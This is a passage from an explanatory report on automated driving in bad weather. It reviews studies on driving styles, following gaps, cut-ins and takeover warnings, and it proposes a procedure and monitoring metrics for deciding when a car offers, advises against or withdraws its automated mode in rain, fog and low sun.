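After the drive, people rated the sporty car about one point out of 10 lower if it had rained. In rain, they were 3.3 points more relaxed in the cautious car than in the sporty one. Haselberger and colleagues measured comfort, relaxation and trust, so their results don't show how many more people would have switched the automation on. But a driver who has been tense for five kilometres of wet bends is unlikely to want to hand over control again.

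### Did rain affect the cautious style too?

In the ratings the paper's participants gave after each drive, only the sporty style was significantly worse in rain. But in the ratings they gave during the drive, both the sporty and the cautious styles were significantly less relaxing in rain (p < 0.001 for each).

The tables support both statements. The cautious car's score after the drive fell by about half a point in rain, but a study of 32 people could easily miss a drop that small. There were many more ratings during the drive, which makes small differences easier to detect. However, the researchers analysed these ratings as independent even though each person gave many of them, so the p-values are less certain than they look. Rain probably made people somewhat less relaxed in the cautious car, but they still felt far better in it than in the sporty one.

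During the drive, people rated themselves clearly more relaxed in the cautious car than in the lane-centred one in dry weather. In rain, the two cars' ratings were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.17. A style that feels cautious on a dry road may not feel cautious enough on a wet one, especially if the car keeps up its dry-weather speed. Haselberger and colleagues warn that using one style in all weathers could reduce comfort and perceived safety in bad conditions.

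### Making room for oncoming trucks

The cautious car followed a simple rule for oncoming traffic. Once a vehicle was within 80 metres, the car worked out how far to the right of the lane's centre it should be:

shift = 22 cm × (1 − distance ÷ 80 m)

The calculated shift away from an oncoming truck was zero at 80 metres, 11 cm at 40 metres and 22 cm when the two vehicles were side by side. (The printed equation has a sign error that would make the car move furthest away from distant trucks, but the definitions of its terms make the intention clear.) The car used either this position or the one it would have taken anyway, whichever was further from the oncoming lane. On a straight road it already kept 9 cm to the right, so it started to move when the truck was about 47 metres away. A further limit stopped it from moving sideways too abruptly.

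The sporty car used the same rule but shifted by at most 1 cm, and the lane-centred car did not shift at all. Oncoming trucks made people significantly less relaxed in every driving style except the cautious one, where the rating barely changed (1.34 without a truck and 1.31 with one). In the sporty car, the rating fell from 0.45 to 0.10.

Few people knew why, as only 15% clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to oncoming traffic, and 20% noticed no difference. Designers may therefore be able to make a car more comfortable with adjustments that most users never notice. The sideways shift may not be the only cause, though, because half of the trucks appeared on bends, which the cautious car also took more gently.

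### How long a gap feels comfortable

In *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving*, Siebert and Wallis (2019) tested how far an automated car should stay behind the vehicle in front. They used a stationary simulator and analysed the answers of 35 students, whose average age was 22.

Each student sat through 90 ten-second drives behind another vehicle. The drives combined three speeds, ten time headways and three kinds of view: clear weather, light fog with visibility of 200 metres, and clear weather behind a truck that hid the road ahead. Students pulled a lever towards themselves if the gap felt comfortable and pushed it away if it felt uncomfortable.

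A time headway becomes a distance when multiplied by the speed in metres per second. Two seconds is 28 metres at 50 km/h and 56 metres at 100 km/h. The table gives the shortest gap that most students found comfortable:

| Speed | Clear | Light fog | Behind a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s (21 m) | 2.5 s (35 m) | 2.5 s (35 m) |
| 100 km/h | 1.25 s (35 m) | 1.75 s (49 m) | 1.75 s (49 m) |
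| 150 km/h | 1.0 s (42 m) | 1.25 s (52 m) | 1.5 s (63 m) |

Students wanted a longer gap when fog or a truck made it harder to see. The truck's size may also have bothered them, so reduced visibility may not fully explain the truck result.

Siebert and Wallis conclude that poor visibility can call for a gap to the vehicle ahead that is up to one second longer. That figure comes from the drives at 50 km/h, where a 2-second gap in fog scored 49.9 on a scale where anything above 50 counts as comfortable. With a slightly higher score, the increase would have been half a second, the same as at 100 km/h, so half a second is the more reliable figure to design around.

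A very long gap to the vehicle in front added little comfort in fog. At 150 km/h, lengthening the gap from 1.5 to 4 seconds raised the typical comfort score from 59 to 97 in clear weather, but only from 60 to 62 in fog. Four seconds at that speed is 167 metres, so the vehicle in front was almost at the limit of what the students could see, and they may have worried about losing sight of it.

Slowing down lets the car keep the same time gap in poor visibility without losing sight of the vehicle ahead. If visibility is 100 metres, a 2.5-second gap at 150 km/h puts the vehicle ahead out of sight, 104 metres away. At 50 km/h, the same gap is only 35 metres.

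The experiment did not include rain, and ten seconds is too short for anyone to get used to a gap or bored with it. The participants were also young and probably new to automation. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact values.

### A comfortable gap can be too short

Students accepted shorter headways at higher speeds, whereas engineers often lengthen them. According to *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), adaptive cruise control can lengthen the gap both in poor visibility and at high speed.

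An invented example shows why. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes at 5 m/s². The automated car starts braking half a second later and, because it has less grip on the wet road, brakes at only 4 m/s². To avoid a collision, it needs a gap that covers the distance it travels in that half-second plus the difference between the two braking distances. At 50 km/h the gap is 12 metres, or 0.8 seconds. At 150 km/h it is 64 metres, or 1.5 seconds, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed.

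In fog at 150 km/h, most students were comfortable with a gap of 52 metres, which would lead to a crash in this example. A designer should work out the safe gap first, then increase it where people prefer more distance.

### What caution costs

Longer gaps are harder to keep in dense traffic, because other drivers pull into them. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h with a gap of 2.5 seconds, or 69 metres, and a five-metre car moves into the middle of it. The gap is now 32 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, which is less than the students found comfortable in fog. To restore it, the automated car has to drop back another 37 metres. At 5 km/h slower than the traffic, this takes 27 seconds, and another car may move in during that time.

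Each of these cut-ins delays the user by only 1.3 seconds, so even 20 of them add less than half a minute to the trip. The unease they cause may matter more. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 2,164 people rated videos of an automated car on a motorway as other vehicles merged or braked hard. The researchers estimated that perceived risk usually rose around the manoeuvre and then faded more slowly than it had risen. If cut-ins come every half-minute, a user might never fully relax.

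No one seems to have measured how many more cut-ins a longer gap causes in rain. Other drivers may leave more room and change lanes less in bad weather, which would make cut-ins less of a problem than on a dry day.

Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h lengthens a 30-kilometre motorway trip from 18 minutes to 22.5. Whether people mind depends on the conditions. In the French comfort survey, driving 20 km/h below the limit made people more comfortable in heavy rain and traffic but less comfortable on a clear, quiet road. A car that always drove this slowly would annoy its users on most trips to make them more comfortable on a few.

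Driving slowly can make things worse, even in risky situations. In *Trust in what?*, Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021) drove 18 people around a test track in a Volvo that the participants believed was driving itself. A hidden driver used a defensive style on one run and an aggressive style on the other. Median trust was slightly higher with the defensive style (6 out of 7, compared with 5), but one participant called that style "a bit sluggish and a bit stupid".

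The difference between the styles disappeared when the car overtook another vehicle without a clear view of the road ahead, with a median trust of 5 for both. People found the aggressive car too sudden and the defensive car too slow to return to its own side of the road. One said they would not have overtaken there.

So a car can be cautious about which manoeuvres it attempts without being slow to carry them out. In heavy spray, it should stay behind the lorry until it has a clear view, then overtake at a normal pace. Ekman and colleagues also found that people trusted the defensive style more when the car passed a cyclist, because it moved out earlier and left more room. Doing this takes almost no extra time.

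### Should the car drive as its owner does?

Many engineers have assumed that people want an automated car to copy their driving. If that were true, a car could learn how its owner drives in rain and do the same.

The replay in the German experiment is the most direct test of this idea in rain. People rated the copy of their own steering as less comfortable, relaxing and trustworthy than the cautious style. Only 18% clearly recognised it as their own, and 23% saw no resemblance.

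However, the replay copied participants' steering but not their braking or choice of speed, because the simulator controlled the speed even while they steered. It also copied any wobbles they made while getting used to the simulator. Participants made the dry recording on their first trip along the route and the wet one after several trips. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that the replay scored slightly better in rain because people had steered more carefully, but practice is just as good an explanation.

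Other studies also suggest that people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let 14 people adjust an automated car in a motorway simulator until they were happy with it. The car then drove more slowly and smoothly than they had when driving themselves, stayed closer to the middle of the lane and left longer gaps. Some of this may not have been their choice, since software normally holds a lane more steadily than a person does, whatever the settings. Chen, Huang and Zhang surveyed 204 people for *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust towards Automated Vehicles* and found that both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful automated cars more.

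There is also good evidence for matching the car's driving style to the person's own. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had people drive a simulated route themselves and then ride along it in three automated styles. People felt more comfortable the closer the car came to their own speed, lane position and smoothness. The older drivers in Toronto also had a more negative attitude to automation when the car's style differed from their own.

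Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose a woman drives at 80 km/h on a wet road but would like an automated car to drive at 77, in line with the roughly 3 km/h difference in the French speed survey. If she tries cars that drive at 65, 78 and 95 km/h, she will prefer the one at 78, which is also the closest to her own speed. A researcher would correctly find that she is more comfortable when the car drives more like she does, even though she would prefer 77 km/h to her own 80.

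Preferences for driving style also differ by age. In a study by Hartwich and colleagues, summarised in Peng and colleagues' work on older passengers, drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar style, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred one faster than their own. Older people may drive slowly because of their eyesight or reactions, and may see no reason for a car without those limitations to do the same. It is unknown whether they would still prefer the faster style in rain.

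People may also want a car that drives the way they think they drive. One of the older passengers in Delft praised the car for being like him, because he said he also drove "quite defensive". He was comparing the car with his impression of his own driving, which may not have been accurate.

Copying people's driving works least well in bad weather, because their habits are a poor guide in those conditions. *Real-World Data-Driven Analysis of Environment- and Context-Dependent Driving Behavior* (2025) found that drivers left longer gaps at night and in the cold, but that rain made less difference. Siebert and Wallis cite a simulator study of thick fog in which some drivers dropped back until they lost sight of the vehicle ahead, while others moved closer to keep it in view. A car that learned from the second group would follow too closely in fog, when it needs the most room.

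### Adapting the style to the conditions

A car could instead start with a cautious style and adjust it to the road, the weather and the person. Research on such cars has grown in 2025 and 2026, but most of it is about how to build them, and little of it tests whether people like them.

In *Investigating Driver Behavior in Complex Traffic Situations While Driving Partially Automated Vehicles*, Köning, Miličić and Bogenberger (2026) studied 20 drivers of partially automated cars in a real city, looking for signs that a car could use to detect demanding traffic. As traffic became more complex, drivers braked more often but more gently, and their gaze moved around more. The changes were small, but a car could measure them all. Braking early and gently is also a reasonable model for the car's own behaviour.

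*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly asks a passenger for their preference and uses the answers to choose the next driving style to try. The passenger has to sit through styles they dislike while the car is learning, so the method uses prior knowledge to shorten the process. Passengers shouldn't have to go through this in heavy rain, but a preference learned on dry roads may not hold on wet ones, since the cautious car lost most of its advantage over the lane-centred one when it rained. A sensible compromise would be to learn the person's preference in dry weather and then apply a fixed reduction in speed and cornering in rain.

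*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and adjusts the car's driving to a passenger's reactions during the ride, including motion sickness. The tests so far use three simulated passengers, Alice, Bob and Zoey, each defined by a set of equations. Alice's satisfaction, for example, rises with the car's speed. The tests can show that the software responds to a preference, but real passengers may have different preferences from the simulated ones.

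Whatever method a designer uses, the driver has to be able to see that the car has reacted. In the pedestrian experiment by van Elburg and colleagues, some participants said they trusted the calm car more after it braked in good time, and comfort generally rose once it had stopped. Similarly, if the car slows down and leaves more distance to the car ahead as heavy rain begins, the driver can tell that it has detected the rain. The car in the fog experiment by Tomasevic and colleagues kept its speed, so drivers had no such sign.

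## Deciding when to offer, advise against or withdraw the automated mode

A car should not offer its automated mode in conditions that the car or the driver can't handle, no matter how many drivers would accept it. Where the mode is safe, drivers' willingness to use it should affect how the car offers it.

### The procedure

The decision has four steps:

1. List the conditions that drivers will meet.
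2. Strike out those beyond the system's operating limits.
3. Strike out those in which the driver could not take back control in time.
4. For each remaining condition, choose whether to suggest the mode, make it available silently or offer it with a warning.

The list of conditions should use things a car can measure, such as visibility in metres, water on the road, the height of the sun and the speed of the traffic, rather than a vague term like "bad weather". Each combination of conditions needs its own entry, because a system may handle rain or dense traffic alone but not both together. Low sun should also be listed, even when the road is dry.

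For the second step, the designer needs tests of that car, since cars perform so differently in rain and fog. An untested condition should count as outside the limits.

The third step depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, a driver who is watching the road must be able to notice the car's mistakes and correct them. A car that loses its view in low sun without alerting the driver does not meet this requirement. At Level 3, a driver who has been reading must be able to take the wheel and deal with whatever is ahead. Thick fog at normal speed does not meet this requirement, as the takeover experiment by Li and colleagues showed. At Level 4, the car must be able to stop safely by itself in the given conditions.

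Suggesting the automated mode makes sense when most drivers want it and the weather and traffic are likely to stay the same. In safe conditions that put many drivers off, the car can leave the mode available without drawing attention to it. A warning is best when the car can cope now but may soon reach a limit, so that drivers know before they switch the mode on that they may have to take over.

An invented Level 3 motorway system might come out like this:

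| Condition | Within the limits? | Could the driver take over in time? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow queue, dry, daylight | Yes | Yes | Suggest |
| Steady light rain, daylight | Yes | Yes | Make available silently |
| Light rain, with a storm 15 km ahead | Yes | Yes, if the request comes early | Offer with a warning |
| Dry night, unlit road | Yes | Not yet tested | Do not offer |
| Thick fog | No | No | Do not offer |

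Advising against the mode is weaker than making it unavailable. Advice is mainly useful at Level 2, where drivers can often switch the system on in unsuitable conditions that the car can't detect. A warning in the owner's manual gives little protection, though, because drivers may not know they are in such conditions. If the car can detect the conditions, it should prevent the driver from switching the mode on.

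### Should reluctance count?

Some would offer the mode wherever it passes both safety checks, whether or not drivers want it. People generally come to accept automation by using it, so a driver who never tries it in rain may never learn that it works there. In *Does users' experience and evaluation of level 3 automated driving functions predict*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2023) questioned 438 people after drives in prototype cars on European roads. Those who felt at ease and found the system useful were the most willing to use it again.

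This side also argues that drivers benefit most from help when driving is hardest. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Driving Automation Alerts During Rainy Weather Conditions* (2024) cites an analysis of 169 spells of rain, during which the risk of a crash was 70% higher than normal.

Both arguments have weaknesses. The European trials included no heavy rain and little night driving. If feeling at ease makes people want to use the mode again, a tense first ride in a downpour could put them off. A single foggy stretch seems to have had that effect in the simulator study by Tomasevic and colleagues. The 70% figure describes the risk to human drivers. They face more danger in rain, but automation may not be able to remove it.

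Others think it is reasonable for a driver in heavy rain to keep driving manually until she knows more about what the car can detect and what it will do next. If the car repeatedly prompts her to switch to the automated mode, she may come to trust it too much.

The best evidence for this worry comes from *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The researchers lent 29 drivers a Volvo with Level 2 automation for four weeks. In the second half of the trial, drivers were more likely to handle a phone, eat or take both hands off the wheel when using the automation than when driving manually.

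Two of the three groups had training that emphasised the system's limits, and their inattention grew over the four weeks. The third heard mainly about its benefits and was inattentive from the start. This is weak evidence against promoting automation, because the third group also had newer software and somewhat different commuting habits. Its drivers spent 22.6% of their motorway time on distracting tasks, compared with 13.4% and 11.8% in the other groups. These figures include manual driving, so the third group's drivers may simply have been more easily distracted. The researchers also excluded video that was too dark to analyse, which leaves out much of the night driving.

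In the experimental part of the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, however, drivers had a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it, possibly because they were paying more attention to the road. Drivers' reluctance to use automation is also an unreliable safeguard, since they leave it on in low sun, where it can fail without warning.

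Both sides are partly right. Drivers' reluctance is good evidence about whether they would welcome a prompt, so it should inform the fourth step. It should have no influence on the second and third steps, which concern safety, because designers can test safety directly and reluctance is poor evidence of it.

It is unclear whether prompts make reluctant drivers confident or careless. A manufacturer could find out by randomly setting half of its cars to suggest the automated mode in moderate rain and the other half to make it available without a prompt. After a few months, it could compare how much drivers in each group use the mode and how well they take back control. If prompted drivers use it more and take back control just as well, the case for prompting is much stronger. Until someone runs such a trial, leaving out the prompt is the more cautious choice, though some drivers who would have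 benefited from the mode will never try it.

### A thousand hours of driving

Suppose a group of drivers spends 1,000 hours in conditions that pass both safety checks. The hours below are invented, and the percentages come from the earlier illustration based on the fog and close-following results.

| Condition | Hours | Drivers willing | Hours of use | Hours of unwanted offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
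| Clear, light traffic | 700 | 80% | 560 | 140 |
| Heavy traffic | 150 | 64% | 96 | 54 |
| Rain | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Rain and heavy traffic | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| **Offering everywhere** | **1,000** | | **721** | **279** |
| **Leaving out rain and heavy traffic together** | **950** | | **706** | **244** |

Leaving out the combined condition loses 15 hours of use, or 2%, and avoids 35 hours of unwanted offers, or 13%. If gaining an hour of use matters as much as avoiding an hour of unwanted offers, the designer should leave that condition out.

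More generally, an offer is worth making when

share willing × value of an hour of use > share unwilling × cost of an hour of unwanted offers.

In clear weather and light traffic, offering the automated mode is worthwhile if the benefit of an hour of use is at least a quarter of the harm from an hour of unwanted offers (0.2 ÷ 0.8). In rain, the benefit must at least equal the harm. In rain and heavy traffic together, it must be at least 2.3 times the harm (0.7 ÷ 0.3). This figure is uncertain. It would be 1.2 if 45% of drivers were willing to use the mode and 4.3 if only 19% were.

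An hour of automated driving may well be worth more in the worst conditions. If automation prevents the same proportion of crashes in all weathers, an hour of use in rain prevents 1.7 times as many crashes as a dry hour, because the risk is 70% higher in rain. The 15 hours are then equivalent to 25.5 dry hours, which is still less than 35. The higher crash risk in rain would not be enough to justify the offer, but the offer might be justified if heavy traffic raised the risk further or if drivers also valued the chance to rest.

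On the other hand, unwanted offers may bother the driver very little. If the car prompts her once every half-hour, she will get 70 messages in 35 hours, and she can dismiss each one in a second. Many people would accept that in exchange for 15 hours of help on the worst roads.

Prompts can do more harm indirectly. In *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), a simulator study of a system that gave drivers real-time advice, participants found advice annoying when it conflicted with their own judgement, and some ignored it. A driver who keeps dismissing offers in the rain might turn off all prompts or stop reading messages, including safety warnings. If annoyance reduced use in the other three conditions by just over 2%, it would cancel out the 15 hours gained.

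The designer can avoid most of this trade-off. If the mode is available in rain and heavy traffic without a prompt, willing drivers can still use it for up to 15 hours, and nobody gets an unwanted message. The car could also record who has accepted the mode in similar conditions and prompt only those drivers. This would work well if the same 30% of drivers accept every time, but poorly if every driver accepts 30% of the time.

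### Warning the driver and handing back control

A driver who learns about heavy rain in advance can decide whether to be driving when it arrives. FHWA tested rain warnings with 80 drivers on a wet track in Maryland. Sprinklers on the car sprayed its windows, and a water truck had soaked the road enough that drivers felt the car skid slightly. Drivers received warnings of poor visibility and a slippery road on a screen, by voice or both.

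The warnings caused no abrupt changes in driving, and drivers generally rated them useful. However, drivers were already driving in rain and following another car at a set speed, so they had little reason to react. The test shows that a short message is unlikely to startle people in rain, but it doesn't show that the message helps them prepare.

Half of the drivers used adaptive cruise control, which the researchers had set to its shortest gap, one second. These drivers followed the car ahead three to four metres closer than the others did. A car that warns its driver about a slippery road should also lengthen the gap it keeps.

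Giving the reason for a warning can help drivers take over, though they may like the system less. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, tested 54 people, mostly students, in eight simulated events that included fog, rain and an unlit junction. Coloured lights in the car showed how uncertain the system was. When the lights turned red, half the participants also saw a short explanation, such as a message that the fog was too dense.

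When drivers had to take over, the car alerted them only three seconds in advance. Drivers who saw explanations reacted faster and kept further from a collision, and some took over before the alert. They also steered less steadily, found the automation less useful and were less willing to accept it. The statistical tests seem to treat repeated measurements from the same person as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

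Acceptance can fall without the design being at fault, because a driver who knows that dense fog is impairing the automation has good reason to want it less. Huang and colleagues recommend slowly pulsing lights along with explanations where safety matters most. Their results support the explanations better than the pulsing, which increased workload without improving takeovers.

The best time to hand back control is while the driver can still see. Suppose a car is approaching a fog bank at 100 km/h, and its designer wants to give the driver 10 seconds to take over and another 30 seconds to get used to driving before the fog begins. At 28 metres a second, the car has to issue the takeover request about 1.1 kilometres before the fog. Its sensors may have a much shorter range than that, so it would need information from a weather service, roadside equipment or other cars.

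Such information will sometimes be wrong or missing. If the car discovers the fog only on entering it, it should slow down at once and keep driving while it asks the driver to take over. NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla is a useful guide to what a designer should measure in this case:

- How long after the obstruction comes into view does the system recognise it?
- How long does the system then take to alert the driver?
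- How much time passes between the alert and the system switching off?
- Does the car brake, slow down or steer in the meantime?

A delay at any point leaves the driver less time. If a system gives ten seconds' notice but takes eight seconds to detect fog, a car travelling at 100 km/h will be 222 metres into the fog when the alert sounds.

How control passes between driver and system can also affect whether drivers step in on their own. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to Level 2 systems that let them share the steering are more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer. In gusty rain, a driver should be able to make a small steering correction without losing all assistance.

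Once the mode is off, the car should wait for several minutes of steady conditions before offering it again. If it offered the mode in every gap between showers, the driver would have to take over repeatedly. With the wait, the driver would use the mode slightly less but avoid many of these takeovers.

### Showing what the car detects

A driver might be more willing to use automation in rain if a display showed her that the car had detected the vehicle ahead. Research so far suggests that such displays can increase trust but have less effect on what people let the car do.

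Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, showed 206 licensed drivers computer-generated images of two trips. On a busy motorway, another car cut in and the automated car braked hard. On an empty suburban street, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, until a school came into view from behind trees. Half the drivers saw only navigation and speed. The other half also saw all the information the car was using and what it planned to do.

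Each trip had three scenes. After each scene, participants chose what they would do, and the researchers converted that choice into a level of automation from 0 to 3. For example, taking over counted as 0 and checking a phone as 3.

The extra information slightly raised trust and comfort, but it changed the level of automation people chose in only one of the six scenes, when the car slowed down for no visible reason. The setting mattered much more. People gave the car less control on the motorway than on the suburban street in every scene, including the first, before anything had gone wrong. A display may help when the car's behaviour puzzles a driver, but it probably won't persuade someone who thinks the road is too dangerous for automation.

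The study had no rain or night scenes, and participants only imagined the trips. The motorway was also busy while the suburban street was empty, so the difference may come from the traffic as much as from the type of road. Tanevska and colleagues raise the possibility that people felt safer on the suburban street because it was slow, and overlooked the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. If so, a designer who chose where to offer automation based on trust would choose some of the wrong places.

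In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) studied repeated use. Fifty people in the United States watched videos of rides through the German city of Ulm, one each morning and evening for three days. An overlay coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and road signs yellow. Icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether the software expected them to cross. The researchers used real image-recognition software and left its mistakes visible so viewers could see how uncertain it was.

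Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3, and mental workload didn't change. But everyone saw the overlay, so the study can't show whether it caused these gains or whether they came from watching six uneventful rides.

Half of the participants wrote comments, which are more informative about the design. Ten people complained about mistakes, such as the software marking a statue as a person or missing people at a bus stop. Nine found the colours and flickering icons distracting. One wrote that "at night the sign detection was very messy", because the software had mistaken lights for signs. Another asked whether rain would stop the software from recognising people with umbrellas. The study could not test this because the weather was the same in all the videos.

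Earlier experiments on showing drivers the system's uncertainty had mixed results. According to Jansen and colleagues, symbols that signalled the system's limits increased trust in one study, while bars and percentages reduced it in others. Perceived risk may explain some of the disagreement. In an experiment by Ha and colleagues, which both 2025 studies cite, detailed explanations produced the most trust when the situation seemed low-risk and the least when it seemed high-risk. Heavy rain would usually seem high-risk to drivers, so an explanation that reassures them on a dry road might worry them in the rain.

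Jansen and colleagues cite research in which a display built trust only if people could check it against what they saw. In fog, drivers have the greatest need to know what the car has detected, but they can't check whether the display is right. They may trust it if it has been accurate in clear weather, even though the sensors may work less well in fog.

A display for bad weather should be simple. It could highlight the vehicle ahead, which was the overlay people in the Ulm study liked best, and show why the car has slowed down. Drivers who want more detail could turn it on. If the car can no longer reliably identify what is ahead, the display should show this even if it lowers trust, because the driver may need to act.

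### What to track after launch

Tests can't include every mixture of rain, light and traffic, so decisions about when to offer the automated mode have to continue after the car goes on sale. United Nations rules for driverless systems now take this approach. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must also keep reporting how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

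The switch-on rate, meaning the share of available hours in which drivers use the mode, is an obvious figure to report. It is also misleading, because a manufacturer can raise it by offering the mode less. In the 1,000-hour example:

| Where the car offers the mode | Hours of use | Switch-on rate |
|---|---|---|
| In all four conditions | 721 | 72% |
| Everywhere except rain and heavy traffic together | 706 | 74% |
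| Only in clear weather and light traffic | 560 | 80% |

The last policy has the highest rate but helps drivers least. The rate also changes with the weather. In a wetter month with 500 clear hours, 200 in heavy traffic, 200 in rain and 100 in both, it would fall from 72% to 66% even if no driver changed her mind. A manager who saw only the overall rate might think customers were losing trust in the car.

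Even a rate for one condition can mislead. A driver who switches the mode on and then off again after ten seconds has probably rejected it. One who uses it constantly in low sun may not realise how badly it can fail there. A manufacturer should therefore record several things for each condition:

- Hours available, hours of use and hours of manual driving
- How soon drivers switch the mode off, and how often they dismiss prompts or turn them off
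- How long the car takes to recognise poor visibility, and how long drivers take to regain control
- Hard braking, near-collisions and crashes, including those in the minute after a takeover
- At Level 2, how long drivers look away from the road

The records need consistent labels. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting in its investigation of poor visibility.

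The worst conditions also produce the least data. If drivers use the mode for 100,000 hours without a crash, the true rate could still be about 3 crashes per 100,000 hours, the upper end of a 95% interval. In the example, drivers would reach 100,000 hours of use in clear weather and light traffic after the mode had been available for about 180,000 hours across all conditions, but reaching the same total in rain and heavy traffic together would take about 6.7 million available hours. Near-collisions and late takeovers are more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem much sooner.

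Before launch, the manufacturer should decide which results would make it withdraw the mode in a given condition. For example, it might withdraw the mode in rain if drivers braked hard after takeovers twice as often in rain as in dry weather. Without such a rule, the manufacturer will be tempted to keep offering a popular mode in conditions where drivers are struggling to take over.
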